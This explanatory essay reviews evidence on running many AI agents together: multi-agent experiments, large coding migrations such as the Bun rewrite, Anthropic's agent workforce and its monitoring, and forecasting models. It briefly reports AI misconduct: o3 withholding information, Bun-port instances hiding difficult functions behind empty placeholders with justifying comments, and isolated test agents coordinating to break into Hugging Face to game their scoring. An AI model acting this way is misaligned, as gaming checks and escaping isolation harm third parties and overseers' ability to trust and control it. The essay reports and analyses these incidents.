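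Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 132. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, fewer than the 103 completed by the weaker o3-mini. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could clearly request information and submit its work. Its private notes often included plans to withhold pieces of information. They described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the game did not involve bargaining.

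The reverse experiment, in which the system made the requests and the agents only had to answer, is harder to interpret. In it, o3-mini fell from 50% of the maximum to 17%. If it had merely been uncooperative, automatic requests shouldn't have made it so much worse. The large number of requests may have confused it.

The researchers then doubled the number of agents. The last column of the table gives the parallelisation exponent that would produce the change in total output.

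| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Tasks per agent | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 16.1 → 14.6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 13.2 → 10.2 | 0.63 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 10.3 → 9.4 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 8.4 → 4.1 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 7.5 → 6.1 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 6.2 → 5.4 | 0.80 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 3.4 → 3.7 | 1.09 |
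| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 1.2 → 1.4 | 1.19 |

Six of the eight models did less per agent in the larger group. The other two had done so badly in the small group that their results could hardly get worse. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are wide, so neither of those exponents is strong evidence by itself. Results from a game about passing on information may also be weak evidence about research.

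Yadav and colleagues report a much larger decline, with GPT-5-mini's "pipeline efficiency" falling from 95.1% with ten agents to 30.3% with twenty. But the two figures seem to measure different things. The first is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the pieces. The second equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that twenty agents could complete. The group of ten scored about 38% on the second measure, so the comparable fall is from about 38% to 30%.

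Explicitly telling the agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Paying a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's. Neither change gave the models new abilities, so much of the lost output came from their default behaviour.

### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a social network where over two million AI agents post and comment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Superminds Test* whether such a group becomes more intelligent than its members without anyone organising it. They posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, through accounts that looked like any other agent's.

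At least one commenter answered correctly on 0.19% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that many of the agents use, scored 7.0% and 15.7% alone. But 98.4% of the posts received no comments, so the comparison mostly measures whether anyone replied. A correct answer appeared in four of the 35 discussions that took place, and the group settled on it in three. The two models alone answered five and seven of the same questions correctly. About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

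Easier tasks also drew few replies. In one, the researchers posted a school arithmetic problem and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 posts, 93 received no reply from other agents. Twelve agents attempted a solution, and eleven combined the facts correctly. In another task, agents only had to continue a count. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 replies gave the right next number.

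The study is good evidence that putting a very large number of agents in one place does not make them a group mind. Two million people on a social network wouldn't do well at this test either. The study provides little evidence about what agents could do if someone organised them, because nobody had asked these agents to solve problems or rewarded them for trying.

### Does structure bring the gains back?

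In *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers can slow a project down, because everyone has to keep everyone else informed. He recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists around one person in charge. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested both ideas on AI agents that build web applications.

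The researchers first varied the size of an ordinary team from one agent to 32. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. They call this the efficient size, but an agent in a larger team may use fewer tokens simply because it has less to do. Total token use rose throughout, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the applications in this experiment, so we can't tell what the additional agents contributed.

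Then they built a "surgical team" of agents, in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. If 32 agents can all talk to each other, there are 496 pairs, but a coordinator with 31 specialists needs only 31 connections. Across five applications, the surgical team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives its agents separate roles. The surgical team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took nearly six times as long.

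The comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is fairer because both used about the same number of tokens. The structured team completed 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code completed 82.0%. The team did better on three applications, tied on one and did very slightly worse on the last, but it took about a third longer on average. With only five applications, the two performed about equally well. Wu and colleagues never varied the size of the structured team, so their results don't show that structure lets a team keep improving as it grows.

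Li, Gu and colleagues describe MacNet, a 2025 system in which each agent passes its work only to certain others instead of to the whole group. Its developers scaled it to hundreds or thousands of agents and found that performance improved and then levelled off, without the decline seen in open discussions.

### Where groups clearly win

In the controlled experiments, groups had their clearest advantage in finance. With centralised groups, average scores rose from 28% to 74% for Google's models, from 28% to 64% for Anthropic's, and from 47% to 79% for OpenAI's. Groups usually used more tokens, so a useful comparison would be a single agent given the same number.

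*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes an experiment in open physics research. Agents looked for ways to increase the energy gap of a fractional Chern insulator, a state in which the electrons in a material act together as if they carried fractions of a charge. The gap protects the state from disturbance. The researchers report that a swarm that shared its findings did better than isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota. They attribute this to the swarm's agents trying a wider range of ideas, combining ideas from different agents, and building on one another's results.

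On a scale where 1 means no strong result, the best score on the first of two theoretical models was 7.1 with five agents, 10.6 with 18 and 10.8 with 48. On the second, the scores were 16.3, 15.6 and 16.1, so using more than five agents made no real difference. The extra agents added less work than their number suggests, because each agent did less in the bigger swarms. On the first model, the typical agent ran 235 evaluations in the swarm of five and 52 in the swarm of 48.

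This problem suits a group unusually well. A calculation shows whether a proposed design is better, so agents can build on another agent's claim without trusting it. They can also explore many designs at once, and half of one good design may improve another. The results are some evidence that communication helped agents find designs they wouldn't have found alone, though a single agent that searched for much longer might have found them too.

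Structured debate has also produced small gains in mathematics. Li, Gu and colleagues reproduce results in which Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, working alone, solved five of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition (16.7%). In a debate, it solved six (20%).

Companies have begun to build groups of agents into their products. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has an "ultra" mode in which the agent directs its own subagents. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system that organises several copies of a coding agent, includes this mode among its comparisons. Such a commercial product doesn't have to beat a single agent on the same budget if its users mostly want the work sooner.

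### Why copies bring little variety

Copies of one model share their training and therefore most of their habits, so averaging their answers leaves most of their shared error in place. Kim and colleagues report a redundancy score of 0.41 for centralised groups and 0.50 for decentralised ones. They define the score in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, and in another as the average similarity of the agents' outputs. Neither definition measures how often the agents make the same mistake, which we would need to know to predict the gain from averaging.

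Roles given by prompt don't seem to have much effect on how accuracy varies with the number of agents. Li, Gu and colleagues removed their agents' personalities, beliefs and expertise, one at a time and then all together. Accuracy changed, but it still rose and fell with the number of agents.

Discussion can remove the variety among agents. The same researchers cite a 2026 study by Shehata and Li, in which agents gave up their own reasoning to agree with the group, even when they had already worked out the right answer. In the 2011 experiment on estimates, people's answers converged in much the same way. If agents wrote down their answers before reading any others, they would at least leave a record of where they first disagreed.

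Mixing different models is an obvious remedy, but the main experiments on group size provide little evidence about it, because Li, Gu and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues deliberately used one model at a time. The *Superminds Test* provides weak, indirect evidence. It gave nine models the MoltBook discussions, with any explicit answers removed, and asked them the 35 questions again. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. In one case, a comment about how squaring coordinates distorts a shape led GPT-5.1 to abandon a wrong answer about the image of a sphere. A single outside remark can therefore help, but most of the remarks on MoltBook were useless.

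There is even less evidence on agents with different training. A fair test would compare a group of specialists, each trained on a separate subject, with a group of copies of a generalist trained on all the same material, using the same amount of computation for both groups. If the specialists did better, that would be good evidence that specialisation helps AI systems as well as people.

### Weak models or weak groups

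Some of these failures probably come from the models rather than from working in groups. An agent that withholds information in a game with nothing to bargain for is making a mistake, and one sentence of instruction largely stopped some models from doing it. An orchestrator that assigns three agents to a three-step job manages the group badly. A better one would give the job to a single agent, so a well-run group should never do much worse than one agent alone. Most of the models in the controlled experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may already make fewer of these mistakes.

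Other problems would remain even if the agents were perfect. In the information game, even the program that always cooperated finished its tasks only every second round, because it had to wait for replies to its requests. Serial work leaves all but one agent idle, however clever they are. If every agent reads everything, the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the group's size; otherwise some agent will miss something important. Shared blind spots, by contrast, come from using copies and would be smaller in a group of varied minds.

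The advantage of dividing up a large body of material is harder to classify. Tran and Kiela found that single agents no longer outperformed groups when they couldn't use their context well. Models that handle long texts better will need less help with the tasks in today's tests, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of groups shrank as the underlying models improved. But every model's context is limited, and people tend to give more capable models larger tasks. An agent that can read a company's accounts alone may still need other agents to help audit a whole industry.

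## What large AI workforces have done in practice

Most groups in the controlled experiments had fewer than fifty agents and worked on tasks that researchers could repeat many times. In 2026, companies put larger groups to work on their own products for days or months at a time. No company is known to have repeated its project with a single agent on the same budget, and most accounts come from employees of the company that sells the agents. These cases therefore show little about whether organisation helps, but a good deal about how much work many instances can finish and where they have to wait for people.

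### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a large project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running and building software written in JavaScript. He wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Releasing the same memory twice, or using it after releasing it, can crash the program, and Bun had many bugs of this kind. The compiler for another language, Rust, normally rejects code with these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to translate it by hand.

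He finished in 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He set up about 50 workflows in which instances repeatedly took tasks from a list, did them, reviewed one another's work and made corrections. Up to 64 instances worked at once. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, the instances translated all 1,448. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says this stage took about two days, and none of the new code worked at the end of it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, or 250 for each of the 64 instances. The instances fixed these, ran Bun's tests and repaired whatever failed. The number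 of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner accepted the new version when every test passed on all six platforms. The rewrite took eleven days, so faster translation could have saved at most about two of them.

The port took about a thirtieth of the time that Sumner had estimated for people, and most of the gain seems to have come from running many instances for long hours. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000 hours, while 64 instances running day and night for 11 days would put in about 16,900. On these figures, an instance did about a third as much per hour as an engineer. That probably understates the instances' speed, because 64 was the peak number and they sometimes had to wait for a slow disk or a long test.

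The instances wrote 690 million tokens in all. At 68 tokens a second, the speed Cerebras's comparison implied for Fable 5, one instance would need 117 days to write that much, not counting time spent reading and running tests. By this rough comparison, the group finished at least ten times faster than one instance writing the same amount would have. A single instance might have needed to write less, though, since part of the total came from having two other instances review every line.

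Three engineers could have done the same translation, so the port didn't require any ideas that people couldn't have come up with. But Sumner says Bun would never have given up a year of improvements to do it. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and continue fixing its bugs one by one.

### Why the work divided so well

Anthropic's guide to large code migrations explains why such projects suit AI agents. Instances can translate thousands of files at once, and the old program specifies exactly what the new one should do. Each fault the compiler or a test finds becomes the next job, so nobody has to think up tasks. This partly answers the objection that a manager would first have to create jobs for all of Karnofsky's millions of copies.

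Bun's tests mattered most. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run unchanged on both the old version and the new. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Without them, somebody would have had to read about a million lines of new code, which at 500 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Sumner read samples and concentrated on whether the reviewing instances were catching real errors.

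Some of the work still had to happen in order. Sumner needed the translation guide first because every file depended on it. The old program also had circular dependencies between some of its parts, which Zig allowed but the new structure didn't. The instances had to resolve these before most of the compiler errors would appear.

Coordination problems appeared within two minutes of starting the full run. All the instances shared one folder, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the instances across four copies of the project, with 16 in each, because a copy for every instance would have filled the disk. He also stopped individual instances from running the compiler, which was too slow for all of them to use. Human programmers run into the same problems, but usually not this quickly.

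### Copies that check copies

At least two other instances of Claude reviewed the code each instance wrote. Reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the author had passed a piece of memory to another part of the program, which would close it a moment later. Rust would already have freed the memory by then, so the program would have used it after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer found the fault, which is the benefit that theory predicts from a fresh copy.

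Copies also made the same misjudgements as one another. When Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, instances began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, which compile but do nothing, and adding long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner noticed the pattern and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The reviewers were able to enforce this rule once he had supplied it, and the problem was gone within a few hours.

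Sumner's team found 19 new bugs after adopting the port and has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's *assert* checks that something is true and always runs the step inside it. The compiler removes Rust's similar-looking *debug_assert!* from the version that users receive, and this also removed a step that Bun needed. The author, the reviewers and the tests all missed this. Copies would probably share this sort of error, though human translators might well have missed it too.

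Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge. Willison (2026) independently checked one point by searching the Claude Code program on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust source files, which is good evidence that Anthropic distributes the new version to its customers. Sumner also quotes a developer who had memory leaks in the old version and found that the new one handled the same cases perfectly. Nobody outside the company seems to have measured how the port compares with what a human team would have written.

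### A migration that ran three times

Anthropic's guide describes a second project, by Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group. Over a weekend, he used hundreds of agents to rewrite an internal Python tool as 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Building the tool for one type of computer used to take about eight minutes and now takes about two seconds.

Krieger redesigned the program instead of translating it line by line, and he had no existing tests that would work on both versions. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic jobs on the old program and the new one and compared the results. It later designed a larger set of tests, and for four nights in a row it ran them and fixed what failed. This shows that agents can build some of their own checks, but Claude could do so only because the old program supplied the right answers.

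Krieger also ran the entire migration three times. He threw away the first two results and kept only what he had learned about the instructions. A manager could hardly ask a human team to finish a large program twice for practice. When labour is this cheap, a whole project can serve as an experiment, which changes how people work as well as saving time. The tool is internal, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of how well the new version works.

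Such projects may soon be routine. Genewein and colleagues cite the Bun port as an example of what AI can now do at high cost. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a $165,000 project would cost about $645 four years later.

### More code than finished software

Most software projects don't start with a finished program that shows what the result should be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review then became the constraint, a case of Amdahl's law. If a team can review 20 changes a day and its agents write 50, 600 changes will be waiting after 20 working days, and a faster model would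 only make the queue longer.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap across a much wider group of developers. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

If coding had taken up about 36% of the work, tools that made it 2.8 times faster and left everything else unchanged would raise releases by 30%. That share is believable, since developers also have to decide what to build, test it and deal with users. But activity is a poor measure of progress. Developers may use the faster coding to try out ideas they later drop, or they may put more into each release, in which case counting releases would understate the benefit. These explanations don't account as well for the flat downloads, which suggest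 that the extra releases didn't attract many extra users, perhaps because people have limited time to try new software.

### Thirty thousand agents at one laboratory

Anthropic has the largest AI workforce with published figures. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes regular reports on the share of a laboratory's research that AI does. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

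Anthropic rated AI's role in its research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

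These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise since February is so large that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

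People can supervise such a workforce only by relying on other machines. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. Each week, a separate system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work, and staff receive about 50 of the most serious. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand, so staff see at most about one record in a million this way. They presumably read many others in their work, but these can only be a tiny share of the total.

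### How much faster did research become?

Thirty thousand extra researchers would be a huge increase for any laboratory. Yet Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report for August, AI had made research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast.

The two claims can both be true. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. If AI also made the roughly 64% of work that it shares with people go 1.5 times faster, the total speed-up would be about 1.9 times. This treats the percentages as shares of working time, which they may not be.

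We can learn little from the number of agents alone. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 human researchers and adds 30,000 agents, and its progress doubles. If each agent does as much as a person, the workforce has grown elevenfold, so most of the extra labour was wasted (a parallelisation exponent of about 0.29). If each agent does a tenth as much as a person, the workforce has only doubled, and none of the extra labour was wasted. An outsider who doesn't know how much each agent contributes therefore can't tell how efficiently the agents work together.

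METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

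This conflicts less with Anthropic's August statement than it seems to. Suppose the pace of research rose from one unit to two. If AI supplied just over half of the extra unit, the pace without AI would have been nearly 1.5, so AI made research about 1.3 times faster. If AI supplied all of it, AI made research twice as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 gave a September estimate of at least 1.5 times, which falls within this range. AI alone could therefore have doubled the pace, but METR's central estimate doesn't imply that it did.

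METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other laboratories go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

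The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no general acceleration. METR's access puts it in a much better position to judge than an outsider, and its staff reportedly hadn't expected such a large effect. But the result covers only one company over about a year, and more computing power or better human ideas could explain part of the faster progress.

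### Research without an answer key

Anthropic's agents seem to do best at work whose results somebody can check. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a much smaller scale in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

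Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge another answer harshly. Even so, instances could keep repairing Bun until a million checks showed that it worked, but no program can determine whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Running more copies would have produced more papers to judge without making any of them better.

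Mathematics lies between the two, because a computer can check a proof but not whether the theorem is worth proving. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by one of its unreleased models, many with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a modest number of the manuscripts contain new and correct theorems, AI has already gone beyond repeating what people had done. But that wouldn't show that the number of instances or their speed was responsible. Running many instances may explain much of the collection's size, but any single theorem may simply reflect a model that is better at mathematics than its predecessors.

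### Agents that organised themselves

In all these projects, people decided how the agents would work together. In July 2026, a large group of agents organised themselves without being asked. OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

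On MoltBook, by contrast, two million agents mostly ignored one another's questions. OpenAI's test had far fewer agents, but they faced the same evaluation, so one agent's findings were likely to be useful to the others. A common task may do more than a large membership to get agents working together, though one incident can't establish that, and the two cases also involved different models.

The incident is good evidence that large groups of agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to, but not that they think better than one agent doing the same total amount of work. The agents communicated a great deal, averaging 58 messages and files each, but some of that traffic may have repeated what others already knew.

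## Forecasting models of fast and numerous AI researchers

Anthropic estimated in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Forecasters study a later stage, when AI researchers need no human help and are faster and more numerous. Nobody has seen such a workforce, so they use equations from growth economics to estimate what it could do.

### Effective labour

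The forecasters' first step is to convert speed and number into a single quantity, *effective labour*:

$$L=s\,N^{a}$$

Here *N* is the number of researchers, *s* is their speed-up, and *a* is the parallelisation exponent (1 if nothing is wasted).

Output rises in proportion to speed because speed doesn't change how people work together. If everyone in a laboratory worked ten times faster, and its experiments also ran ten times faster, the laboratory would go through the same discoveries, meetings and mistakes in a tenth of the time. With ten times as many researchers at normal speed, some would wait for results and others would duplicate their colleagues' work. If *a* is 0.5, they would get only 3.2 times as much done.

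Suppose a company's computers could run either 10 million AI researchers at normal speed or 200,000 at 50 times normal speed. The total thinking time is the same, but the smaller group supplies 3.2 times as much effective labour if the exponent is 0.7, and 15 times as much if it is 0.3. Speed usually costs extra, though. In February 2026, a customer could run 15 ordinary instances of Claude Opus 4.6 for the price of one that ran at 2.5 times the speed. At those prices, ordinary instances were better value at any exponent above about 0.34.

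*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets the exponent *a* at 0.75 for research in the whole economy and *b*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. As with Moore's law, historical data determine only the ratio *b*/*a*, here 3.2. An exponent of 1 with *b* = 3.2 would therefore fit the data equally well, but it would predict a much bigger jump from a sudden increase in researchers.

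With the paper's values, a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort raises technology to about 50 times its starting level, or more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. But a note in the paper suggests the exponent may fall as the number of researchers grows, because they would share out the most easily divided tasks first.

### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the effect of full automation without choosing an equation. They compare three imaginary AI companies. (The H100 is a chip made by Nvidia for AI.)

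| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Today's median | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

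AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 subjective years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. He argued that if cutting labour that much makes progress at least ten times slower, a similar increase should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess was that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

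AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, whereas NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's. Greenblatt made the steps unequal to allow for the greater waste in larger groups. With an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger,

$$5^{0.7}\approx 3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50^{0.3}\approx 3.2$$

so the two increases in staff are worth about the same. Multiplying each by the 50-fold difference in time gives about 154 times as much effective labour for one step and 162 times for the other. Nearly all of this comes from speed.

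The estimate that 160 times as much labour produces 20 times as much progress already allows for diminishing returns, since it implies that progress rises with only about the 0.6 power of effective labour when computing power is fixed. Speed and number don't explain all of the gain, because everyone at AutomatedCorp is also as good as the best people alive. The 20x applies only to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building AI, and not to the progress that comes from buying more chips.

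If Greenblatt is right, AutomatedCorp would do twenty years of a large company's research in one year. That would be superhuman in practice, even if none of its researchers had an idea that a human couldn't have.

The figures of 200,000 copies and 50x come from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures, and Greenblatt says he gets similar numbers. Only part of his 50x comes from faster thinking. A factor of three comes from working day and night, and some of the remaining 17x or so comes from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker models. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than it had with its earlier model. A major reason was that it now expected less help from AI before full automation.

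### Does the argument work in both directions?

Greenblatt's best defence of the symmetry is to imagine aliens who have as much computing power as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could draw up the same table, with a company much like one of ours as their AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help, and we have no obvious reason to think that extra labour stops helping at exactly our level.

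Still, someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would be crippled and that AutomatedCorp would gain little. In a standard economic formula, labour *L* and computing power *C* combine to produce progress:

$$P=\left(\tfrac12L^{\rho}+\tfrac12C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Labour and computing power both equal 1 today, and *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. The lower *ρ* is, the more the usefulness of each input depends on having enough of the other. The table shows what happens if labour changes 160-fold and computing power stays the same.

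| *ρ* | Labour cut 160-fold | Labour raised 160-fold | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13x slower | 13x faster | none |
| −0.2 | 23x slower | 6.8x faster | 32x |
| −0.4 | 39x slower | 4.2x faster | 5.7x |
| −1 | 81x slower | 2.0x faster | 2x |

The symmetry holds only in the first row. In the others, companies have roughly balanced the two inputs, so having much less of one hurts far more than having much more of it helps. Greenblatt considers this objection using the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much wouldn't help. He doubts that it applies, because the computing power behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If *ρ* were as low as −0.4, extra chips should have become nearly useless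 long ago, yet companies still want more.

The most damaging objection to *Slow corporations* seems to me to come from a commenter who criticised the thought experiment but not its conclusion. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to work, which is too short for an ordinary training run. It would do badly partly because it has so little labour and partly because researchers developed today's methods for a very different mix of labour and chips. If AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, people would have automated far more of it by now. The fair comparison would be a SlowCorp with that automation, and the commenter admitted having no idea how fast it would progress.

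Another commenter accepted most of the argument but thought 10x more likely than 20x, because a thousand research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over. Someone replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, about the lowest in the literature the replier knew of, 50 times as many workers would still give about a fivefold speed-up. The 50x speed-up matters much more than the extra staff, so doubts about parallel work shouldn't lower the estimate much.

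One participant in the discussion questions the gain from speed because they think the returns to planning an experiment for longer fall quickly. To a researcher working at 50 times human speed, a one-week experiment would seem to take almost a year. The researcher could spend that time planning the next experiment, but researchers learn to judge which experiments to run mostly by seeing results, and the results would arrive no faster.

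### Experiments near full scale

In a more precise version of the bottleneck view, the limit is the number of large experiments a company can run. Suppose a company's best model takes 10,000 units of computing power to train, and its researchers trust only experiments that use at least 1% of that. With 100,000 units available, they can run 1,000 experiments. If the computing power needed for training and the amount available both grow a thousandfold, they can still run only 1,000.

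On this view, the huge growth in computing power since 2012 is not evidence that labour and chips can replace one another, because the input that matters barely grew. Commenters supported this view by noting that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. One asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic.

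The reply was that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model. They might use about a thousand times less training computation, which would set them back a little over four years in algorithmic progress but let them run many experiments close to full size. If they were working 20 times faster, they would make up the loss in a few months. The reply also included an objection to the strictest version of the bottleneck view, which would make today's discoveries irrelevant to future, larger models. But developers still use the transformer, the basic design behind language models, after scaling it up enormously.

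Recent evidence gives the bottleneck view some support. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that many algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with

$$\text{capability}=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training computation. With *T* = 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips.

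Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, accept that a fixed supply of chips limits experiments and that training each new model can take months. They expect both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computation needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a fixed level of accuracy fell 18-fold. Such savings help if researchers keep studying models of the same size, but much less if they have to study ever larger ones. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, which AI laboratories know far more about than outsiders do.

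### A limit on working in parallel

A more basic flaw in the formula *sN*ᵃ is that it allows enough researchers to achieve anything in an arbitrarily short time. Suppose ten engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in a year. With an exponent of 0.75, the formula implies that 20 million engineers could do it in ten minutes.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a similar factory to argue that this can't be right. The engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times, and adding more engineers can't remove those steps. A company that doubles everything it uses to make cars can at least make twice as many cars, but a second team of researchers adds nothing if it writes the same paper as the first.

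Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer:

$$\text{effective research}=\min(\text{research inputs},\ \text{parallelisation technology})$$

*Parallelisation technology* means whatever allows people or machines to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. An accurate simulator of the factory would be another, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers has limited progress more than the technology has. Automation could reverse that by suddenly making researchers abundant.

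What happens next depends on how quickly the limit rises.

| Parallelisation technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates, but later |
| Only fast enough to support steady exponential growth | Progress may become faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

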